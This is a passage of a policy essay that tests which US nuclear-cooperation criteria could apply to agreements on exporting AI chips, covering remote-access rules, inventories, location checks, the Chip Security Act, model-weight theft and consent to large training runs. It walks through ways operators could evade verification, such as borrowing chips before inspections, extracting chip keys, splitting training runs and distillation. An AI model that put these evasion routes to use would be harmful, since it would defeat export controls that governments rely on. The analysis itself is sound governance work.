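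The legal basis for this rule is weaker than for ordinary chip controls. The Export Control Reform Act covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, and renting out computing time does not move any item. The Bureau therefore attached the control to the chips and counts a later change of use as a transfer. An owner whose chips have not moved since they arrived could argue in court that it has not transferred anything. Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

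The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would close this gap by adding remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can regulate under export control law. The department could then require a licence for the rental itself. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has asked Congress for a law of this kind to back the November rule. The bill would make the rule harder to challenge, but it would not set the 12 million figure in law or require the department to keep a limit at all. It would also place no obligation on the partner government, which is in the best position to find out who controls a company registered in its capital.

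Suppose such a company wants 5,000 chips. Its registered owners are local, its engineers used to work in Shenzhen, and it plans to hand the models it trains to a single Chinese buyer. The November rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so it may well apply, but only if the data center's operator knows about the buyer, and the registration papers would not reveal one.

A consent clause based on size would handle this better than one based on nationality. The partner could guarantee that no customer of any nationality uses more than 10 percent of the center (3,500 chips) without US approval. The clause would not have to name China, and American officials would examine the few customers who rent enough computing to matter, though these would include harmless ones, such as a national university. For smaller customers, the agreement could keep a limit like the one in the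 November rule, applied to all Chinese customers combined so that ten of them could not rent 290 chips each.

### How inspectors would find a breach

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips despite the existing rules. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill the state company's data center about 13 times. Egan cites 140,000 for 2024. Together, these figures would mean that smuggling more than doubled in 2025, but they come from different sources and so are weak evidence of a trend. According to the Center for AI Safety's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, has said that the cases it catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg".

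Inspectors checking the state company's data center would start with a list of its chips. Nvidia would report the serial number of each chip it ships, and the company would report which rack each chip went into. Inspectors would then need to look for those specific chips, because a company that sold some illegally could leave them on the list.

The next step is a visit, during which inspectors can check a random sample instead of all 35,000 chips. If 350 are missing (1 percent), a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 3,500 are missing, 30 checks give about the same chance, but if only 35 are missing, it takes about 3,000. Visits are therefore good at finding large diversions but require many more checks to find small ones. These odds hold only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and arrive at short notice, since a company with a week's warning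 could borrow chips from another site. Inspectors should also verify each chip's identity electronically, because anyone can put a new label on an old chip.

Between visits, a location check can show whether a chip is still roughly where it should be. A trusted server near the data center sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds must therefore have come from within 600 kilometres, while a chip 3,000 kilometres away needs at least 20 milliseconds to reply. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

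Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the check can only place a chip within a region and would miss a sale across town. It would also fail if a thief extracted the secret key, because a computer left in the data center could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Chips in a data center cut off from the internet cannot answer an outside server, so the Center for AI Safety suggests on-site audits there. It cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips as evidence that the method is practical elsewhere. The most common sign of a smuggled chip would be a missing reply, and someone would then have to visit to find out whether the chip had been stolen or had broken down.

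None of these checks would reveal the 10,000 rented chips, which never leave the building. To find them, inspectors need the operator's customer records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of monitoring and control by readiness. For billing, cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how many hours, and Ansari counts these records among the methods that regulators could use today. Identity checks are nearly as ready. Their main weakness is that a customer can spread its work over several cloud companies, none of which sees the total. A partner government could combine the records of every large data center in the country.

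Software can also guess what a customer is doing from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false if training runs were rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 jobs in the state company's data center are training runs, and that the software is wrong about 5 percent of training runs and 5 percent of other jobs. It would find 19 of the 20 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors could follow up those 68 cases, but could not treat a flag as proof. Ansari also notes that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

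Electricity readings are even less precise. They can confirm that a 100-megawatt center is running at about the expected size, but 350 chips account for only 1 megawatt, and ordinary changes in workload would hide a difference that small.

| Method | 350 chips shipped to China | 350 chips sold across town | 10,000 chips rented to a front company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number list alone | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
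| Surprise visit, 300 chips sampled | 95% chance of finding it | 95% chance of finding it | Misses it |
| Signal-delay check | Finds it if the chips must reply regularly | Misses it | Misses it |
| Customer records | Misses it | Misses it | May find it, if the records are honest |
| Electricity readings | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last column is the weakest because customer records depend on the honesty of the operator, which is owned by the government that signed the agreement. American auditors would need access to the billing system itself, since the operator could leave information out of a summary.

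Even a good lead is of little use if nobody follows it up. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records to find out whether American officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking condition

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably detect diversion. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) printed in late June keeps this one-year deadline, which replaced the 180 days in the original bill. If Congress passes the Act with the defence bill this month, the requirement could take effect as late as December 2027.

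The bill uses "mechanism" broadly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits of the buyer's site would qualify and that the Commerce Department chooses among the options. Rehman writes as a layperson and quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Signal-delay checks are another option, but the department could choose audits and comply with the Act without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman also objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. This is a serious flaw because sampling depends heavily on surprise, but the department could correct it in its regulations.

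Under the March version, the department must also issue a rule requiring reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, or when someone tampers with it. The department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so they might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, if at all. The department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have to. A statutory agreement would need this record most, because without it inspectors would have no list to check.

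The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

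Nvidia's behaviour since then supports Foster's account. On 30 November, the company announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay. It already covers more than 100,000 chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the results are for audits by the Bureau. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

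This improves on serial numbers, but it may not apply to the state company, which is a neocloud only to the extent that it rents out its chips. Nvidia's condition also does not bind buyers of AMD chips, and Nvidia can drop it at any time. Nvidia has a commercial reason to enforce it leniently, since it would be reporting on its own customers. Its other recent condition shows how much a seller's limit can differ from a regulator's. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud companies must earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. If revenue is proportional to chip use, the state company could meet that condition while renting about 17,000 of its chips to Chinese customers, whereas the November rule would allow only about 300.

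Buyers may accept tracking more readily than the industry's public position suggests, as long as they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would promise to install Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval. The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) offers the same bargain in its findings, which state that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partners.

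A partner government could put that bargain into an agreement. Only the partner can grant a right of inspection. The Act can require an exporter to arrange audits of the state company's data center, but it cannot make the host country issue visas to the auditors or let them into a government building.

### A test of promises without inspection

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China shows how much a seller country can achieve with promises alone. Egan and Sanders thought those promises hard to verify. The text of the rule (Federal Register 2026) shows that they were right about some of the conditions but not others.

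The rule lists nine items that an exporter must certify or document. The Bureau can check four of them without going to China: the chip's specifications and American sales, the adequacy of US supply, the cap on shipments to China, and a test by an independent laboratory. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, run the test there, and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself.

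The other five concern what happens after delivery:

- The chips have no military, intelligence or weapons use, and nobody involved in such uses gets remote access.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its customers, which the exporter describes to the Bureau.
- The exporter lists the planned remote users in China and seven other places, and those with headquarters there.
- A buyer that rents out computing will not pass on models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless the Bureau agrees.
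- The buyer's site has physical security, which the exporter also describes.

For all five, the exporter depends largely on what the buyer tells it. The Bureau promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule gives it no right to enter a Chinese data center. Checks inside China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation, which it has not promised.

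Certifications like these still have some value. An exporter that lies to the Bureau risks prosecution, so Nvidia has a reason to ask its customers hard questions and keep the answers. But that risk falls on the exporter rather than the buyer, who can misuse the chips. If a Chinese data center described excellent customer checks and then ignored them, Nvidia could truthfully say it had passed on the description it received.

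The laboratory test is the rule's only physical inspection, and it happens before the chips leave the United States. Security may not be its main purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) quotes press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the U.S. review exists so the government can collect a 25 percent fee on the chips. The government charges the fee as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

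If the state company had bought its 35,000 chips on these terms, American officials would know exactly what the chips could do and have a written description of the site's security, but they would have no way to learn that 350 chips had gone missing. An agreement should therefore pair each promise with a right to check it: inventories and visits to account for the chips, access to billing records to check remote users, and site inspections to check security.

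### Securing the building and the models inside it

Criterion 6 requires "adequate" physical security for nuclear material. Agreements usually make this more precise by referring to the IAEA's published recommendations, which call for stronger protection for more dangerous material and larger quantities. A chip agreement could similarly scale security with the size of the site, requiring guards and locked cages at a small site and much stricter access rules at a large one. It could also refer to a published standard, as G42 does, so the two governments would not have to negotiate every security measure.

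The Commerce Department has a precedent for checking such standards in advance. When it extended its programme for trusted foreign buyers to include data centers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), it promised to review applicants against "detailed and verifiable criteria". Verifiability matters more than detail, because an inspector can test whether a door records everyone who passes through it but can only give an opinion on whether a site is secure enough.

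The state company's chips would be hard to steal. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack holds 72 chips and weighs more than a tonne, so stealing 350 would mean removing about five racks, probably with a lorry and an insider's help. The next inventory would then reveal the missing chips.

Stealing a model is much easier. Suppose an American developer rents 10,000 of the chips to serve its customers in the region and keeps a copy of its model in the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it abroad in 13 minutes. An inventory would not reveal the theft, because the original stays in place. For some models, the theft would do more harm than losing the chips, because the thief gets the result of training without paying for it.

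Detection has to rely on the traces that copying leaves. The operator can log every request to read the model's files and limit how much data leaves the building. With a limit of one gigabit a second, the same theft would take more than two hours, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing it. A tighter limit would protect the model better but restrict how many customers the site could serve. The agreement should require the state company to report a suspected theft of weights as quickly as it would report a missing chip, and let the developer read the logs directly.

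Export rules no longer help much with this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the Bureau deleted that control in November 2026. The H200 rule requires a promise about models trained on the exported chips, so the published rules require a commitment on weights from Chinese buyers but not from G42. An agreement with a partner would have to create the duty itself.

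The partner's intelligence service could order an employee of the state company to copy the American model. The government that promised to protect the weights would then be stealing them, and it controls the guards and the police who would investigate. Encryption offers some protection, because the chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs and the developer can hold the keys outside the country. But an attacker with months of private access to the hardware may find a way around this. Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, since nobody can build hardware that resists every attack, and compares this with the IAEA's approach. Seals would at least show American inspectors that someone had opened the racks.

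Finding a broken seal does not recover stolen model weights. Keeping the most capable models off a site protects them better, and the agreement could let the United States decide which models the site is secure enough to hold.

### Taking the chips back

A nuclear explosion or the end of a safeguards agreement triggers criterion 4. Both events are rare, serious and hard to conceal, so the two governments are unlikely to disagree about whether one has happened.

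A clause for chips should use the same kind of triggers, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, a failure to account for more than 1 percent of the chips, or a decision by the host government to seize them. Inspectors would know about a refusal the same day. Suspected remote access by a Chinese company would be a poor trigger, because the evidence would be customer records that the state company could dispute for months.

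Delay in returning exports matters more for chips than for nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that returns it ten years late gives back almost all of what it received. If the state company's $1 billion of chips last four years and lose value evenly, they lose about $250 million a year. Suppose a breach occurs after 18 months and the dispute, dismantling and shipping take another year. The United States would then recover equipment worth about $375 million, and might have to pay for it. Its nuclear agreement with India, for example, requires it to pay fair market value for anything it takes back.

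Old chips remain useful, however, because developers keep learning to train models with less computing. At the rate Egan reports, after two years the same 35,000 chips could train a model that would have needed eight times as many when they arrived. The chips would be behind those in the newest American data centers, but a country that wanted a model with a particular dangerous ability would be closer to it than on the day of delivery. A provision for recovering the chips is therefore worth including in the agreement, even if their price later collapses.

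The United States also has to persuade the partner to return the chips. It cannot send soldiers into a state-owned building in a friendly country to take them, so a demand for return works only if refusing would leave the partner worse off than complying.

The threat of withholding future chips can be much stronger, depending on the partner's plans. If the state company wants only this one building, a ban would hardly affect it until the chips wore out. If the building is the start of a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi, with room for 1.75 million chips, the company has received 2 percent of the chips it wants and would lose the rest. The threat weakens with each delivery, which is a reason to keep early shipments small. It also weakens if Chinese companies can offer a good substitute.

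Ending support would put pressure on a partner that plans no expansion. The state company depends on Nvidia and its suppliers for software updates, security fixes and spare parts. Without this support the chips would keep running, but new models might not work well on them, and each failed part would reduce the center's capacity. The damage would build over months, and the United States could stop it by restoring support, which makes this a better penalty for a breach the partner might still correct.

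In practice, the Commerce Department has been reluctant to interfere with chips already in use. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that when the department announced in 2026 that it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' data centers outside China, it did not make those centers stop using their chips or cut off servicing. Its November rule also targets future supply, threatening "future export restrictions" on data centers that keep serving large Chinese customers without a licence. For countries that tolerate evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security is considering import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a move to a less favorable country group.

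Chips that the United States could switch off remotely would be a quicker remedy than any of these. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks spread over each chip would stop it from working when its authorization runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the chip's area. But no working prototype exists, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips had such features. An agreement signed now could not rely on these features, but it could require the partner to accept them in later shipments.

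The hardest case is a small breach at an important site. Suppose that managers at the state company secretly sold 350 chips, and that the remaining 34,650 run the country's hospital records and tax system. Taking back all the remaining chips would punish patients and taxpayers for a theft of 1 percent, and the partner would probably refuse. Knowing this, American officials might never make the demand, in which case the clause would not deter anyone.

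The agreement should let the United States seek partial remedies. It could reduce the next shipment by several times the number of missing chips, so that if the company sold 350, it would receive 3,500 fewer. If more went missing, the United States could end support for the part of the center that the company rents out, while leaving the public services alone. It could also require the state company to hand over operation of the site to an operator that both governments accept. The chips would stay in the country and the hospitals would keep their records, but the managers who sold the 350 chips would no longer control the site.

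## Nuclear criteria with no workable counterpart

The other six nuclear criteria go beyond the goods that the United States delivers to cover what a partner makes from them, what it uses them for, and even facilities to which the United States contributed nothing. A chip agreement could keep lasting safeguards (criterion 1) and consent to enrichment (criterion 7) in reduced form. A drafter would have to write different and weaker terms to replace safeguards on all of a country's activities (criterion 2), the ban on military use (criterion 3), approved storage (criterion 8), and duties on facilities built with American know-how (criterion 9).

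Critics often reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists the critics' main reasons: AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The reasons are easiest to see when each criterion is examined separately, because each depends on particular facts about nuclear material, some of which are also true of chips.

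Three of the nine criteria, on military use, retransfer and physical security, come from earlier law, and Congress added the other six in 1978, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations*. Of those six, only the right to demand goods back suits chips well. Most of the others concern what a partner can make from American material, which for a reactor is plutonium. The chip equivalent is a trained model, which is a file.

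### Safeguards for as long as the goods last

Under criterion 1, safeguards stay on American nuclear goods, and on plutonium and enriched uranium made with them, for as long as the partner controls them. Such lasting safeguards suit plutonium because it stays dangerous for longer than any government lasts. IAEA inspectors can also weigh and analyse it, and calculate how much a reactor should have produced from the fuel that went in.

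The promise is easier to keep for chips because they wear out or become obsolete in three to five years. The state company in the earlier example, with 35,000 Blackwell chips in one building, would have to accept inventories and visits until it scrapped the last chip, even if the agreement ended first. That burden is modest, and the same requirement would have prevented the apparent lapse of G42's licence conditions in July 2026.

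The promise is unworkable when it has to cover what the chips produce. Ansari points out that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to fissile material. Nuclear inspectors look for a shortfall. If 100 kilograms of plutonium went into a store and 92 are there now, 8 kilograms are missing, which is about enough for a bomb. The state company could sell copies of its model to ten buyers and still have the original, so inspectors would find no shortfall.

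Even with honest records, it would be hard to tell which models the promise covered. When a reactor burns fuel from two suppliers, the parties can divide the plutonium in proportion, so if 60 percent of the fuel is American, American conditions apply to 60 percent of the plutonium. Nobody can divide a model that way if a company trained it on both American and Chinese chips.

Models can also be used to make other models. A bank might adapt the state company's model to its own records, while a university uses the model's answers to train a smaller one (a technique called distillation) on computers it bought elsewhere. If the promise covered every model derived from the first, it would soon reach much of the country's software, but if it covered only the first, distillation would be an easy way around it. Ansari describes the same loophole in rules based on computing thresholds, where a developer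 trains a large model, never releases it, and distils a smaller one that falls below the limit.

A supporter of criterion 1 could answer that a promise has value even when nobody can track the goods. If a copy of the state company's model turned up in Shenzhen, that would breach the promise, and the United States could cut the next shipment. Ansari also cites research suggesting that copying a model of several terabytes is somewhat easier to notice than copying a small file. These are good reasons to make the partner guard particular models at a particular site, but they don't justify lifelong safeguards on everything that comes out of a chip. Inspectors would have to search computers far beyond the data center, and no inspectorate exists even for data centers, though Belfield proposes an agency to audit them.

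A duty to guard models need not last long. Egan reports that the computing needed for training halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that took all 35,000 chips one month to train could be trained in a month on about 1,500 of them three years later. By then many others could build one like it, so guarding the old copy would achieve little. A three-year duty, renewable for models whose dangerous abilities are still rare, would cover the period that matters most.

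The agreement's term should probably also be short. The usual 30-year term of a Section 123 agreement would span about seven generations of chips, and even the shortest initial term in Kerr and Nikitin's list, Turkey's, is 15 years. Several nuclear agreements renew automatically every five years, while those without a renewal clause need a new text and a new review by Congress. With a five-year term and no automatic renewal, Congress would review each partner's agreement six times in 30 years. Those reviews would be a lot of work, but automatic renewal would leave old thresholds in place long after they stopped making sense. Whatever the term, the duties on chips already delivered should continue after it ends.

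### Data centers the United States did not supply

Criterion 2 requires a partner without nuclear weapons to keep IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including uranium it mined itself or bought from Russia. Without this rule, a partner could burn American fuel in its power stations and save its own uranium for a bomb.

The same thing could happen with chips. If the partner also owned a data center full of Chinese chips, it could move hospital records and weather forecasts from those chips to the American ones, then use the freed capacity to simulate nuclear weapons. Inspectors would find nothing wrong with the 35,000 American chips.

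The reasons for covering the whole country are therefore as strong for a chip agreement as for a nuclear one, but a chip agreement could rely on far fewer existing rules and records. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must already accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, so criterion 2 usually requires nothing more of them. No treaty requires a state to open its data centers to inspectors. American officials would be asking to inspect computers that the United States did not sell, and a Chinese supplier could forbid such visits in its contract. The officials would also have no list of those computers, because Nvidia can report the serial numbers only of its own chips and Huawei has no duty to report anything to Washington.

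Large data centers would be easier to find than uranium centrifuges. A state can hide centrifuges in a small or buried site, as the Arms Control Association (2026) notes, whereas a 100-megawatt data center needs a large power supply and gives off heat that infrared imaging can detect. But infrared images do not show what the chips inside are doing. Developers may also come to need fewer large data centers. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, on computers spread across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

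Negotiating wide access for inspectors can end in a refusal, as it did with Saudi Arabia, which signed a nuclear agreement with Washington in July 2026. Criterion 2 requires only the IAEA's standard safeguards. Kerr and Nikitin explain that these limit inspectors to facilities and activities that the government has declared. The Additional Protocol, a stricter arrangement dating from 1997, gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared ones. Saudi Arabia refused to adopt it, so the Trump administration negotiated a separate safeguards agreement. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expects the nuclear agreement to take effect in December, although Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that two senators were seeking a vote to block it early in the month.

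The separate safeguards apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. IAEA inspectors can enter a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and Saudi Arabia must describe every building on the site and its contents. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, objects that these rules appear not to cover uranium mining that Saudi Arabia does alone. If an inspection leaves a question open, the parties only have to consult.

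A chip agreement would probably end up with covered sites too, with inspections where the American chips are and something lighter elsewhere, which could be a national register of large data centers. For every site above, say, 10 megawatts, the partner would declare the owner, the location, the power capacity, and the type and number of chips, whoever made them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry of this kind as one part of a system for halting dangerous training. A single partner could start its own much sooner. American officials could compare the register with satellite images and would have grounds to ask about a 40-megawatt building missing from it, though they would still not know what the Chinese chips were being used for.

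The reach of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is closer to criterion 2, because the agreement would depend on domestic regulation that covers every developer in the country, whatever chips they use. European partners already have a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, regardless of who built the hardware. This approach avoids sending American inspectors into Chinese-built data centers, but it relies on the partner's own regulator. According to Ansari, the EU also depends on figures that developers report themselves. In the state company's case, the developer and the regulator would belong to the same government.

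### The ban on military use

Criterion 3 bars the partner from using American nuclear goods for explosives or, in the words of the U.S. Code, for "any other military purpose". A partner can accept this broad ban because its armed forces have little use for a civilian power reactor. Separate agreements cover military nuclear cooperation. Australia, for example, has a 2010 agreement on civil cooperation and a 2021 agreement on naval propulsion.

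If the same ban applied to a data center in Australia, the Australian defence department could not use American chips there to translate documents, plan repairs or sort satellite images, all of which the United States would presumably want an ally to do. Hatz reports that several critics raise the underlying objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose.

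Chips used for secret work could have a separate military agreement, as nuclear goods do, because armed forces generally want their own guarded buildings for that work. But most of a defence ministry's computing is not secret, and building a separate data center for payroll and translation would be wasteful. In a shared center, the ministry might rent 300 chips on Monday and a hospital the same ones on Tuesday.

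The models themselves also move between civilian and military use. A port authority could train a model to spot ships in satellite images, and a navy could use it to find warships without training it further. Unlike nuclear material moved from a civilian store into a warhead, the model would not go missing from the port authority's servers.

The January 2026 rule for China bans military use. The United States gives up nothing by asking for this ban, since it does not want the Chinese armed forces to use American chips at all. A total ban in an agreement with a partner government would forbid military work that the United States supports.

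A list of banned uses would work better. It could include the design of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks on the United States and its allies, and any work for the armed forces or intelligence services of a country of concern. For partners that are not close allies, the agreement could also limit how many chips the armed forces and their contractors may rent without American consent. Inspectors can check who rents chips more easily than what the chips are used for. They might learn from billing records that a defence ministry rented 3,000 chips, but not whether it used them to process payroll or to choose targets.

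The list would omit much that criterion 3 forbids. The partner could use the chips to plan a bombing campaign that the United States opposed without breaking the agreement, unless the drafters had anticipated that use. A customer with an innocent-sounding name could also do banned work for a long time without being noticed.

### Consent to large training runs

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel. Either can turn reactor fuel into material for a bomb. Both need special plants and take time, so it is reasonable to expect a partner to ask for approval before doing either, as criterion 7 requires.

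A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and the resulting model may have abilities that no earlier model had. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve such runs in advance, as they do with some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. Few companies would bear the burden. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a handful could carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year.

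Nuclear agreements use consent in several ways. The UAE and Taiwan made legally binding commitments not to enrich, while Mexico and Vietnam made political commitments to buy their fuel on the international market, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). Japan received consent 30 years in advance to ship spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. India received consent to reprocess on condition that it first built a new plant under IAEA safeguards. Under the Saudi agreement, the two governments will study enrichment for two years and may then agree in writing to allow it up to 5 percent. Going up to 20 percent would require a second study.

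The Saudi limits work because a single number, the enrichment level, describes the product. Before an enrichment plant starts, both governments know what uranium enriched to 5 percent can be used for, and an inspector can later test a sample. No such number exists for an AI model. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend using the amount of computing as a stand-in, since regulators can estimate it before training begins. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a common threshold for closer scrutiny. The state company's 35,000 chips would reach it in about 33 days if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed.

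The difficulty is how much a developer could do below that threshold:

- **Better methods.** At the rate Egan reports, the 33-day run would take about four days after two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit when a new model matches an older one's test results with less computing.
- **Fine-tuning.** The company could download a model that someone else had trained and published, and adapt it. Ansari reports that this typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing, which for a model at the threshold means less than eight hours.
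- **Splitting.** Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which a developer disguises a run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as 58 separate runs. An agreement could count together all the runs that build on the same model, but inspectors would need honest records to do so.

Nuclear material has a milder version of the fine-tuning problem. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. But finishing that work still requires centrifuges, while the state company would need only a small part of a data center it already had to fine-tune a model.

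Testing the finished model would be more direct than counting calculations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement that limits computer code to 5 percent of the training data and requires the model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research ability. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The test also comes after training, when the developer already has the model.

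Speed would matter more for chip consent than it does for nuclear consent. A two-year study like the Saudi one would take up half of a chip's working life. Even a 60-day review would cost the state company about $40 million in lost value if its $1 billion of chips stood idle, though in practice the company would use them for other work.

The nearest workable term is consent for the very largest training runs, with advance notice for somewhat smaller ones and a yearly review of both thresholds. Developers would object to sending their plans to Washington, where their American competitors have influence. The partner's regulator could review the technical plans instead and tell the United States only the size, date and purpose of each run. This would give American officials warning of the most ambitious projects at sites with American chips. It would not cover dangerous models that developers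 make from existing ones with little compute, and that gap will grow as training methods improve.

### Storing models in approved places

Approved storage under criterion 8 protects plutonium and highly enriched uranium because material in an approved store cannot also be somewhere else.

Washington could approve the building where a model is stored, but that approval would not cover the many copies that can exist elsewhere. The American developer's one-terabyte model from the earlier example fits in the memory of about eight Blackwell chips, so the 10,000 chips the developer rents would hold about 1,250 working copies, not counting backups.

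Nuclear law also depends on a delay between diversion and use that AI models do not provide. Kerr and Nikitin write that when American officials review certain reprocessing requests, they must give "foremost consideration" to whether they would learn of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a bomb. Someone who stole the one-terabyte model could start using it the same day on a single server.

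However, the thief could do little with one server. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that automating forbidden research would usually take unmonitored chips as well as a capable model. Chip controls therefore limit the damage from stolen weights, even though they cannot prevent the theft.

The agreement could require a minimum security level for each class of model instead of approved storage. Belfield cites RAND's five-level scale. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and only the highest levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached even the third. An agreement that required the fifth level then would have excluded every data center in the world, including American ones, so the required level would have to rise in steps.

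A secure site makes a model harder to steal, but the United States would lose the assurance that the model was nowhere else. Security levels would come too late for published models. Ansari notes that once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its weights and nobody can recall or repair it.

### Facilities built with American know-how

If the United States taught a partner how to enrich uranium and the partner then built its own plant, criterion 9 would subject the plant and its products to all the other criteria, even if the United States had supplied no parts.

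The criterion has had little to apply to so far because, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never directly transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons. The Saudi agreement could change that. Press reports describe a possible "black box", an enrichment plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The association warns that information could still leak, for example during the joint study or when the Saudi nuclear regulator asks how the plant works. If Saudi Arabia later built a second plant, American officials would have to show that its design came from the first, and know-how can be hard to trace even for nuclear technology.

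Selling a chip passes on very little know-how. Owning 35,000 Blackwell chips does not teach a country to manufacture them, and Ansari counts only three companies worldwide at the leading edge of production as of 2023. Partners do learn how to use chips in large numbers. American engineers might spend two years at the state company's site, teaching local staff to keep thousands of chips working on one model. Some of those staff might then leave and build a data center with Chinese chips. Under a literal version of criterion 9, the agreement would cover that data center.

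Nobody could say how much of its design came from the Americans, because the staff would also have read published papers and talked to colleagues elsewhere. Secrecy would not delay others for long either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that if leading developers stopped publishing and leaking their methods, others could still learn from open-source developers, who are perhaps several months behind. Enrichment technology, by contrast, has remained hard to obtain for decades.

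The law could sensibly name a few items, such as chipmaking equipment, unpublished training software and the weights of American models, instead of trying to cover know-how in general, but an ordinary export licence would be enough for these items. Weights would first have to go back on the control list. In the spirit of criterion 9, the agreement could also apply the same terms to any further data center in the partner country that an American company helps to design or run. Officials could establish the company's involvement from a contract, without having to trace know-how. Sites that former employees build on their own would remain outside the agreement.

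### All nine criteria

Nobody appears to have assessed the nine criteria individually for chips, so every verdict in this table is an inference. The last column lists published work that supports part of each verdict.

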